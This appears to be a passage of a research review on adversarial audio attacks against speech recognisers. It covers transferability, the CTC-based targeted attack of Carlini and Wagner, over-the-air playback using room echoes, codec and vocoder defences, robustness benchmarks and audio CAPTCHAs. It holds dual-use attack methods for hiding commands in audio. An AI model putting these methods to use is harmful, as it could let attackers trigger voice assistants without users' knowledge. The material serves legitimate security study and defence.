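The 19% transfer rate for images comes from a test that treated them as sound. The team unrolled each 128-by-128 image into a list of 16,384 numbers and passed it through the speech pipeline, including the MFCC step. Neighbouring pixels could end up far apart in the list. When the team trained an ordinary image network with the same number of weights on MNIST, 100% of the adversarial examples transferred, even with a limit on the change to each pixel. The low transfer rate therefore seems to come from how speech recognisers process their input and produce their output.

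The team thinks MFCCs hinder transfer by smoothing the features, which gives the network simpler decision boundaries. Without MFCCs, the transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, apparently because the longer search fitted the perturbation to quirks of the surrogate model. With MFCCs, the number of steps did not affect the transfer rate.

The vocabulary result is harder to interpret. Agreement between copies on ordinary recordings fell from 92% to 87%, and copies that disagree more often on ordinary recordings will also disagree more often on altered ones. The team argues that this drop is too small to explain the loss of more than 20 points in transfer. Moving from nine words to 30 also added training data, so vocabulary was not the only thing that changed.

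Multiplying the transfer rates of individual digits explains most of the effect of longer recordings. If each digit transfers 42% of the time, independently of the others, all four will transfer 0.42⁴ ≈ 3% of the time, close to the 4% measured. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million. An attack that must get every word right can therefore almost always fail to transfer, even if single words transfer easily.

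The calculation predicts a 7% transfer rate for a three-word phrase such as "open the door", but the copies of DeepSpeech never produced that phrase. DeepSpeech's much larger vocabulary, its size or its training data must therefore also reduce transfer.

### How far the digit results apply

The usual digit benchmark gives one label per recording, as did the version of the experiment with 99% transfer. Many digit classifiers also lack a recurrent network, and AudioNet takes raw samples rather than MFCCs. A transfer rate measured on such a classifier can greatly overstate the risk to a full recogniser. No targeted example with a fixed phrase transferred between copies of DeepSpeech, so keeping a speech service's weights secret may offer much more protection than tests on single-label models suggest.

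Evidence from speaker recognition supports this explanation. Systems that identify a speaker regardless of the words spoken have a pipeline much like a speech recogniser's, but they do not output a sequence of characters. Abdullah and colleagues point out that targeted attacks do transfer between these speaker recognition systems.

The study also shows how a toy task can reveal causes that are hard to see in a large system. This worked because the team reproduced the structure of a full recogniser on a small vocabulary. Tests between ordinary digit classifiers would have missed the largest effect, since they all output a single label.

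Even the 99% applies to an unusually easy case for the attacker, because the five copies had the same design, training data and seed. An attacker who had to guess these would probably do worse, but the experiment did not measure how much worse.

The lack of a limit on the perturbation is a more serious problem. Louder examples transferred better in the DeepSpeech survey, and the attack may need a louder perturbation to fool one design than another. Some of the differences in the table could therefore come from loudness rather than from the part that the team replaced. Reporting the signal-to-noise ratio for each row, or repeating the attack with a fixed limit, would show whether they do.

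Changing one factor at a time also reveals little about how factors combine. Replacing the recurrent network raised transfer from 42% to 88% on digits, but transfer stayed at 0% on wav2letter, which has no recurrent network either, so the gain is specific to the small digit task.

The team argued that real recognisers would remain resistant because the parts that block transfer also make them accurate. This is convincing for long sequences and large vocabularies, which any general recogniser has to handle, but less so for MFCCs and recurrent networks. Replacing either left digit accuracy at 94% to 95%, and many newer full recognisers use neither.

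### Recognisers pretrained on untranscribed speech

The clearest exception is in *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022), which studied recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, such as Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. These networks first learn from untranscribed audio, typically by predicting hidden parts of it, and then train on transcribed speech.

The researchers took 85 LibriSpeech recordings and gave each a different LibriSpeech sentence of similar length as its target. The attack had several features meant to improve transfer:

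- It minimised the sum of the losses on two surrogates, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, so that the perturbation could not rely on the quirks of either.
- It ran for 10,000 steps and kept the perturbation that worked best on a third model.
- It left dropout switched on in the surrogates, which changed them slightly at every step.

The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 30 dB, so the perturbation had about a thousandth of the speech's energy. The researchers then tested the clips on 12 other recognisers. They defined targeted success as one minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, with a minimum of zero, and untargeted success as the word error rate against the true sentence, with a maximum of 100%.

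| Victim models | Number | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, pretrained on the same kind of audio as the surrogates | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, pretrained on other or more varied audio | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

Targeted and untargeted transfer need separate measurements, as the last row shows. The four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining almost never produced the attacker's target text, but they still got most of the words wrong.

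The 6–8% may be due almost entirely to words that the transcript and the target happened to share. When the researchers raised the perturbation to 22 dB, targeted success fell to 1–4% on these four models but rose on most of the self-supervised ones.

These percentages can't be compared with those for DeepSpeech or the spoken digits, where a transfer counted only if the whole output matched. A score of 50% could mean that half the sentences came out perfectly or that every sentence was half right, and the difference matters to an attacker who wants a voice assistant to carry out a command.

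To test whether pretraining was responsible, Olivier and colleagues trained versions of Wav2Vec2 without it. These had word error rates of 9% to 11%, against 2% to 3% for typical pretrained versions. Because this gap could have made the comparison unfair, the researchers included a pretrained model that learned to transcribe from only ten hours of speech. Its word error rate was 11.1%, almost the same as the 11.3% of an unpretrained model of the same size.

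They attacked both models with the same clips, made on a larger pretrained Wav2Vec2 model. Character-level targeted success was 43% on the pretrained model and 11% on the other. Two unrelated sentences score about 15% to 20% on this measure, so the 43% is a real effect. However, word-level success was zero on both models. This simpler attack, which used one surrogate and 1,000 steps, only moved the spelling closer to the target. The comparison is good evidence that pretraining affects transfer, but most of the practical threat comes from the stronger attack.

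Targeted attacks barely transferred to the unpretrained Wav2Vec2 models, even though these had neither MFCCs nor a recurrent network, the two parts that hindered transfer in the digit experiment. Removing those parts was therefore not enough to make a full recogniser vulnerable to transferred targeted attacks. Olivier and colleagues first called self-supervision the main cause of transfer. The abstract of the 2023 version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, calls it "a major cause", which is safer because the choice of surrogate and the training data also made a large difference.

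Their results also partly support Chen and colleagues. With dropout switched off, the attack succeeded faster on the surrogate but worked much less well on other models. A perturbation that still works after small changes to the surrogate is more likely to work on a different model. But dropout did not make targeted attacks transfer to recognisers trained from scratch, so a better search could not replace pretraining.

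### Why precise targets transfer poorly

Olivier and colleagues suggest that the number of things an attacker must control explains much of the difference in transfer between images and speech. Two separately trained networks learn overlapping but different features. A simple target, such as one wrong digit, may need only a few features that both networks share, while a full sentence needs many, and the attack fails if the victim's model lacks some of them.

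They tested this idea on images by making the attack's target more specific. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, they targeted the order of the runners-up as well as the top label, for example "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third. More than 30% of the examples transferred when they specified only the top label. As they specified more places, transfer fell towards 10%, about the rate expected from guessing, while success on the surrogate stayed above 95%.

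They also tested an easier speech target, which was to add the word "But" to the start of each transcript. They trained five small full recognisers on LibriSpeech without self-supervision, using different seeds. Across the 20 pairs of models, the attack transferred 18% of the time on average, with a range of 11% to 28%. A single-word change can transfer between full recognisers trained from scratch. This fits the earlier finding that targets close to the true transcript sometimes transferred between copies of DeepSpeech.

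Self-supervision might increase the overlap between the features that different models learn, because predicting the audio itself requires more features than transcribing it. A recogniser can ignore much of the high-frequency sound in speech and still get the words right, so two recognisers trained only to transcribe may rely on different cues. The researchers did not measure this overlap, so their explanation of why pretraining helps is still a hypothesis.

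### Results from 2025 and 2026

Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) have since used pretrained speech representation models to improve transfer. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, they say that most adversarial examples still fail on recognisers other than the one they were made for. Their method steers the perturbation towards basic acoustic features that different recognisers are likely to share. They report that it significantly improved the transfer of earlier attacks to three modern recognisers.

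It is less clear how well attacks transfer between families of recogniser. Whisper, for example, was trained on transcribed audio, without the self-supervised stage used for Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, warn that each generation of recognisers has its own design and way of producing text, so a weakness in one does not necessarily carry over to another.

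*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that did transfer between model families. Examples made on the small version of Whisper worked on other Whisper models and on recognisers based on HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. The attack changes features of the speech and rebuilds the recording with a neural vocoder, a network that turns features into sound, so it is not limited to adding noise. Listeners could not tell 86% of the altered recordings from the originals.

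Schwarzer and colleagues found almost no transfer of quiet attacks between different speech denoisers, or even between three versions of the same one. When they computed a perturbation on two of the versions and tried it on the third, it made the speech sound worse but not unintelligible. An earlier study by Dong and colleagues found that perceptible perturbations could transfer between denoisers, so loudness may affect transfer here too.

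The strongest recent evidence concerns companies that fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the result private. The DeepSpeech survey had already suggested that this practice could leave the private model vulnerable. An attack called CommanderSong had transferred from Kaldi, a public recogniser, to the commercial service iFlytek, and Abdullah and colleagues guessed that iFlytek was using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model.

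Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested whether attacks computed on public speech recognisers transfer to fine-tuned versions of them. They used two versions of Whisper and two other large recognisers, fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They computed untargeted perturbations on each public model, with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, and never queried the fine-tuned one. The perturbations raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The attack still worked after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech.

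A developer can defend against an attack transferred from a public model more easily than against a white-box attack. Let g be the gradient of the private model's loss and u the direction in which the public model is most vulnerable. For a small budget ε, a perturbation computed on the public model raises the private model's loss by about ε·(g·u). Ordinary adversarial training is meant to make g small in every direction, which is difficult for a model with a large vocabulary and long outputs. Nafez and colleagues instead train the private model on adversarial examples made on the public model, which mainly reduces g in the direction u. They also penalise the private model if its internal features for an altered recording differ from the public model's features for the clean one.

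These two steps gave limited protection against an attacker who knew the method and attacked a surrogate fine-tuned in the same way. The researchers therefore added training examples computed from the gradients of both the public and the private model. These examples improved resistance to the better-informed attacker but somewhat reduced protection against attacks made on the public model. For attacks made on the public model, the complete defence cut the average word error rate from 92.6% to 27.8%.

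## Studies of full speech recognition systems

Until 2018, it was unclear whether an attacker could control a full speech recogniser's entire transcript. The best earlier targeted attack, Houdini, worked only if the chosen phrase sounded like the original. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) removed that restriction with a white-box attack on DeepSpeech.

### A loss for a whole transcript

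An attack on a digit classifier raises one of ten scores. For each audio frame, fifty times a second, DeepSpeech outputs a probability for each letter, a space and a blank symbol, so an attack has no sentence score to raise. To produce text, the system chooses one symbol per frame, merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. A blank between two identical letters keeps them from being merged, so "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb".

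Many sequences of symbols therefore produce the same text. The CTC (connectionist temporal classification) loss adds up their probabilities:

loss(x, p) = −log Σ_π Π_i P(πᵢ | x)

Here p is the text, the sum covers every sequence π that reduces to p, and the product covers the frames i. Suppose a recording has only three frames, with these probabilities:

| Frame | "n" | "o" | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
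| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Five sequences give the word "no": n-n-o (0.168), n-o-o (0.280), n-o-blank (0.120), n-blank-o (0.112) and blank-n-o (0.042). Their probabilities add up to 0.722, so the loss is −log 0.722, or 0.33. A real recording has far too many sequences to list, but an algorithm that reuses partial sums computes the total quickly. The loss has a gradient, so an attacker can use it much like the loss of a digit classifier.

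The attack is a version of C&W that uses this loss for the target sentence and keeps the perturbation's peak below a limit. Each time the attack succeeds, it lowers the limit and tries again, until it can't find a quieter successful perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' speech, and chose ten wrong sentences as targets for each. All 1,000 attacks produced exactly the chosen sentence. The attack set no fixed limit on the size of the perturbations, so their size is more informative than the success rate. Their loudness relative to the recording averaged −31 dB, which means a peak about 1/35 as high as the recording's. The 95% interval ran from −45 to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the peak is more than a sixth as high. Carlini and Wagner called the perturbations nearly inaudible and published examples, but they did not run a listening test.

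They also tried harder and easier targets:

| Original sound | Target | Mean relative loudness |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | another sentence | −31 dB |
| Speech | another sentence, simple decoder only | −38 dB |
| Speech | 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can write | −18 dB |
| Classical music | a sentence | −20 dB |
| Speech | no text at all | below −45 dB |

The attack in the second row uses a loss that ignores characters that are already correct, so the perturbation can be quieter. With the CTC loss, if the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already writes "ABCX", making the "A" clearer still lowers the loss. The published formula for the second loss has its two terms in the wrong order, and as printed it would penalise correct characters. The quieter examples work reliably only with a greedy decoder, which picks the likeliest symbol in each frame. A beam search, which compares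 many sequences, often produced a sentence close to the target but not identical. This kind of near miss cannot occur with a digit classifier, because it has no decoder.

The easiest attack was making the system transcribe speech as silence. This may partly explain why long recordings were easier to attack than short ones, since the attacker can erase unwanted sounds and keep the useful ones. Each extra character in the target phrase required about 0.1 dB more distortion.

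### Word error rate in practice

An exact match is a strict test for a sentence. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light", the attacker wants "open the front door", and the recogniser outputs "open the kitchen door", the attack counts as a failure even though three of the four target words are correct.

Compared with the five-word spoken sentence, the transcript replaces two words and omits one, a word error rate of 60%. Compared with the attacker's four-word sentence, it has one wrong word, a rate of 25%. The attack fails if the transcript must match the attacker's sentence exactly, but succeeds if any change from the spoken sentence counts. Against a voice assistant, success depends on whether the software acts on "open the kitchen door".

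*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tests DeepSpeech 2 and a more modern Transformer network built with the Espresso toolkit on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. It reports three word error rates. The first is for unattacked speech, and the other two compare the transcript under attack with the true sentence and with the attacker's sentence. The attack budget limits the change to each audio sample, on a scale where full volume is 1.

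| Condition | Compared with | DeepSpeech 2 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | true sentence | 10.9% | 4.4% |
| FGSM, budget 0.01 | true sentence | 77.9% | 65.3% |
| PGD, budget 0.01 | true sentence | 97.5% | 22.6% |
| PGD, budget 0.2 | true sentence | 111.1% | 139.3% |
| Longer targeted attack | true sentence | 102.4% | 102.6% |
| Longer targeted attack | attacker's sentence | 5.1% | 4.0% |

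The error rate in the last row is as low as a good recogniser's on clean speech, so the attacker got nearly every word of the target sentence. FGSM and PGD also had a target sentence, but they hardly ever produced any of it and only made the transcript less accurate.

On the Transformer, PGD did much less damage than FGSM at the same budget, although it is usually the stronger attack. Its seven steps were probably too few for a good search. When Żelasko and colleagues retrained the network without label smoothing, a training method that discourages overconfident answers, the error rate under PGD rose from 22.6% to 58.6%. They think label smoothing made the network more robust, but it may only have made the gradient less useful to the attack.

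A defence can also stop a targeted attack without restoring the right words. In one study, rebuilding each recording from its mel-spectrogram with a neural vocoder raised DeepSpeech 2's error rate, measured against the attacker's sentence, from 5.1% to 101.8%. The targeted attack failed completely, but 48% of the words were still wrong.

In another test, they retrained DeepSpeech 2 on noisy speech and let the attacker compute gradients through the vocoder too. This adaptive attacker could make the transcript wrong but could not make it match a chosen sentence. The error rate against the true sentence rose from 37.2% to 97.6%, while the rate against the attacker's sentence fell only from 102.4% to 93.0%.

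### Failures that need a text output

Very different failures can produce a word error rate of about 100%. The rate is exactly 100% if the recogniser writes nothing, because every word is missing, and about 100% if it writes an unrelated sentence of the same length. A voice assistant does nothing when it receives an empty transcript, but it may carry out a command when it receives the wrong sentence.

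A recogniser can also add extra words to its transcripts. One version of the Transformer reached an error rate of 485.7% under FGSM. Wrong and missing words can account for at most 100 percentage points of this, so the network must have added, on average, nearly four words for each one spoken. A few very long transcripts can produce such an average.

Whisper can fail in another way because it can translate as well as transcribe. Xie, Cullen and colleagues cite an attack by Raina and Gales (2024) that forces Whisper to translate speech it should have transcribed. Even if the translation were accurate, nearly every word would count as a transcription error.

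Sentences are also partly predictable, and Xie and colleagues tried to use this to attack live speech while the speaker is still talking. Their system, Semantic Gambit, works in four steps:

1. It records the first one to four seconds of speech.
2. A recogniser transcribes this opening.
3. A language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts the next few words.
4. A trained generator uses the sound and the text to produce a three-second perturbation for the speech that follows.

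The attack targeted a large wav2vec 2.0 model with a perturbation that had a hundredth of the energy of the speech. On LibriSpeech, the word error rate rose from 2.05% to 35.63% in the best case.

That case assumes that the perturbation is ready instantly, but the system needs 0.6 seconds on average. Averaging the published results over the four lengths of opening gives a less dramatic picture:

| Delay | With predicted text | With sound only |
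|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.2% | 17.1% |
| 1 second | 17.0% | 14.2% |

With a realistic delay, the language model adds only two or three points, and it is unclear why the text helps. The attack usually became weaker when the researchers replaced the predicted text with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words. They conclude that the text need not match what the speaker says, but the difference could also be due to large variation between trained generators.

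Semantic Gambit also beat a PGD attack that had access to the complete recording. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the PGD search must have been far from optimal. The PGD attack's error rates of 12% to 17% are therefore a poor estimate of the most damage an attacker could do.

A digit task cannot test this idea, because the digits already spoken in a phone number or code reveal little about the next one. For the same reason, it cannot test whether context helps a model withstand an attack. The perturbations barely affected Whisper-small, and the researchers suggest that its decoder can use the surrounding words to make up for damaged sound.

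### Playback through air

Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when they played them through a loudspeaker. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, attacked DeepSpeech again and simulated the playback during the search. They made three changes:

- They restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which ordinary loudspeakers and microphones reproduce.
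- They applied echoes from a collection of 615 room impulse responses. An impulse response records how a room reflects a very short sound, and a program can use it to make any recording sound as if someone had played it there.
- They added random noise.

The researchers searched for a perturbation that worked on average over many echoes and noises. They hid three phrases, "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google", in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. A small loudspeaker played the clips in a meeting room, about half a metre from a microphone. In a second test, they broadcast the clips over FM to a portable radio in the same room.

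For all six combinations of clip and phrase, they found a version that produced the exact phrase in all ten playbacks by loudspeaker and all ten by radio. The signal-to-noise ratios of these versions ranged from 0.2 dB, where the perturbation has almost as much energy as the music, to 13.4 dB. Versions with quieter perturbations, at 4.2 to 14.6 dB, worked 50% to 100% of the time.

The perfect scores probably overstate the true success rate. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%. The researchers also played up to 500 intermediate versions for each combination and reported the quietest one with a perfect score, which favours versions that scored well by chance. Playing the selected versions again would have given a fairer estimate.

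Even with simulated echoes, no version of the attack for "hello world" worked through the air without both the frequency limit and the random noise. With those two but without echoes, the attack worked only when the perturbation was louder than the music, at about −4 dB. Adding echoes allowed the perturbation to be roughly 14 to 16 dB quieter.

An impulse response describes a fixed path from one loudspeaker position to one microphone position. It leaves out people moving around, other voices, distortion from a loudspeaker at high volume, and the noise suppression and automatic volume control in many phones. Yakura and Sakuma's real playback included some loudspeaker distortion, but only in one room and at one short distance. They showed that such attacks are physically possible, but not how often one would work across a living room.

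Yakura and Sakuma also asked 25 people about each of the six clips. Between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, but nobody heard the hidden phrase. Even when given a list of eight phrases, at most 8% picked the right one. The researchers call the perturbations almost unnoticeable, which is too strong, although listeners mostly described poor sound quality and did not suspect a message. The test included no unaltered clips for comparison.

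### Speech Robust Bench

Most errors in daily use come from accents, echoes and background voices. Speech Robust Bench, by Shah and colleagues, covers both these problems and deliberate attacks. Its 114 perturbations include noise, echoes, filters, changes of speed and pitch, computer-generated voices and two kinds of attack. The benchmark also uses real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties.

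Most of the artificial changes have four levels of severity. White noise, for example, has signal-to-noise ratios of 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB, and sped-up speech runs at 1.25 to 2 times the normal rate.

A simple average over these conditions would depend mostly on the hardest ones. Shah and colleagues therefore divide each increase in word error rate by a difficulty score, which they estimate with PESQ and a second perceptual score. The difficulty score is 11.6 for a mild treble boost and 100.9 for the loudest white noise. If each raised the error rate by 10 points, the treble boost would count as about 86 and the noise as about 10. This rightly penalises a recogniser more heavily for failing on speech that still sounds good. However, the normalised figures are no longer shares of words, and an error in the quality estimate can change them a lot. On accented Spanish, one model has a normalised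 score of about 700%, although its word error rate rose by 205 points.

The benchmark does not normalise results for attacks, because each model receives different altered recordings. The table gives results for five English recognisers. Lower values are better in every column.

| Recogniser | Clean word error rate | Ordinary corruptions (normalised) | Attack on each recording (added points) | One universal perturbation (added points) |
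|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Whisper large | 8.0% | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

The ranking of the five models depends on the type of test, so a single robustness score would hide differences between them. Wav2vec 2.0 handled ordinary corruptions worst and attacks on individual recordings best. Whisper base was the most vulnerable to attacks on individual recordings and the least vulnerable to a universal perturbation.

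Some of wav2vec's advantage may come from the loss that the attacks maximize. The attacks try to make the true transcript unlikely, which for wav2vec means raising the CTC loss. An attacker can make this loss very large by making a single necessary letter almost impossible, which may cause only one word error. The benchmark does not test whether an attack designed to cause many word errors would do more damage.

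Added noise is the easiest corruption to test on digits, and it was also among the easiest for large recognisers to handle. Whisper large's normalised score, where lower is better, was 3.1 for environmental noise and 40.9 for conversations recorded by a distant microphone. Single digits cannot reproduce such conversations, in which people interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished.

### Neural codecs as a defence

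A neural codec is a network that compresses sound into a short list of codes and then rebuilds it. Like MP3 compression, it might discard an adversarial perturbation, but it preserves speech better at the same file size. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three neural codecs as a preprocessing step for Whisper base and wav2vec 2.0 base.

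These codecs use a series of codebooks, which are tables of learned values. The first gives a rough approximation, and each later one approximates the remaining error. To store 7.3, for example, a codec might choose 8 from the first table and −0.5 from the second, and rebuild the value as 7.5. A codec with few codebooks loses much of the speech, but one with many may preserve the perturbation, so a medium number might protect best.

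Against PGD that ignored the codec, this seemed to be true. The table gives word error rates on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, with a relative loudness of −60 dB:

| Processing | Whisper base | wav2vec 2.0 base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 5.2% |

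Compressing the attacked audio with MP3 or Opus made wav2vec's transcripts worse than the attack alone did. Random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation had almost no effect on either recogniser, so the attack did not work simply by adding noise.

Choosing the nearest codebook entry blocks the gradient, as rounding does. Prescott and colleagues first tried the usual workaround, which is to ignore the codec when computing the gradient. With this attack and a budget five times larger than in the table, Whisper's error rate was only about 7% with each of the three codecs. The codecs seemed to protect Whisper even better than they had against the attacker who ignored them altogether, which suggested that the adaptive attack had failed.

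They then replaced the choice of one entry with an average of all entries, weighted toward the closest ones. This average changes smoothly, so it has a useful gradient. As the attack progressed, they shifted more weight to the closest entry, and always tested the result on the real codec. This attack caused many more errors with small and medium numbers of codebooks, and removed most of the advantage of a medium number.

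A developer who relied on the first two attacks could therefore have chosen the wrong setting. The third attack might do more damage with a better schedule for shifting the weights, since the researchers used one schedule and did not tune it for each codec. They also tested only untargeted attacks, so the codecs may still make it hard to make a system transcribe a chosen sentence.

### Audio CAPTCHAs

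Audio CAPTCHAs, which websites use to keep out automated programs, involve a task very close to digit classification. They play a series of digits, letters or words, and the visitor types what they hear. Blind users often depend on audio CAPTCHAs because they cannot solve image-based tests.

*Attacks as Defenses* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) reports that programs had solved existing audio CAPTCHAs more than 90% of the time, while people passed fewer than half of them. A program typically cuts the recording into single sounds and sends each to a commercial speech recogniser. The program enters 2 if the recogniser returns "too", and learns to do the same for "crown" if the recogniser regularly transcribes that digit as "crown".

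In this setting, the website alters the sound to mislead the program's recogniser. Abdullah and colleagues wanted the recogniser to write nothing, because even a consistent wrong answer helps the program. Their method, Yeehaw Junction, removes the weakest frequencies in a recording and reduces the strongest to a limit. People can still recognise the word because the strong frequencies keep their positions. The method also adds noise while searching for the limit, because an earlier version of the idea failed when the attacker added a little noise before transcribing.

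One study tested four commercial recognisers on ten digits, 26 letters and 20 command words, with ten recordings of each. Recordings designed to silence Microsoft's recogniser also silenced IBM's 97% of the time, Google's 93% and Wit.ai's 81%, but recordings designed to silence IBM's silenced Microsoft's only 31% of the time.

For a CAPTCHA with six sounds, they assume that the program can identify every sound that produces any text. With Wit.ai, the chance of solving the whole CAPTCHA is then

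(1 − 0.81)⁶ ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 21,000. This calculation treats the six sounds as independent and assumes that the attacker uses only one service. If the failures of Google, IBM and Wit.ai were also independent of one another, an attacker who tried all three would get text for about 27% of sounds and solve about one CAPTCHA in 2,600. In a user study, people transcribed the new recordings more accurately than those from Google's reCAPTCHA.

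The most relevant opponent may be a digit classifier, which must choose a digit even when a commercial recogniser could return an empty transcript. The researchers count a CAPTCHA as broken if a program solves 1% of the tests. For six sounds, a program needs only 46% accuracy on each, because 0.46⁶ is about 0.01. They argue that removing weak frequencies makes it hard to train a recogniser on the altered sounds, but an attacker who knows that every answer is a digit has a much easier task than a general recogniser. A benchmark for this use should therefore include a ten-label classifier trained on altered digits from many speakers. Telephone menus that ask callers to say a number have a similarly small vocabulary, though researchers seem to have studied them much less.
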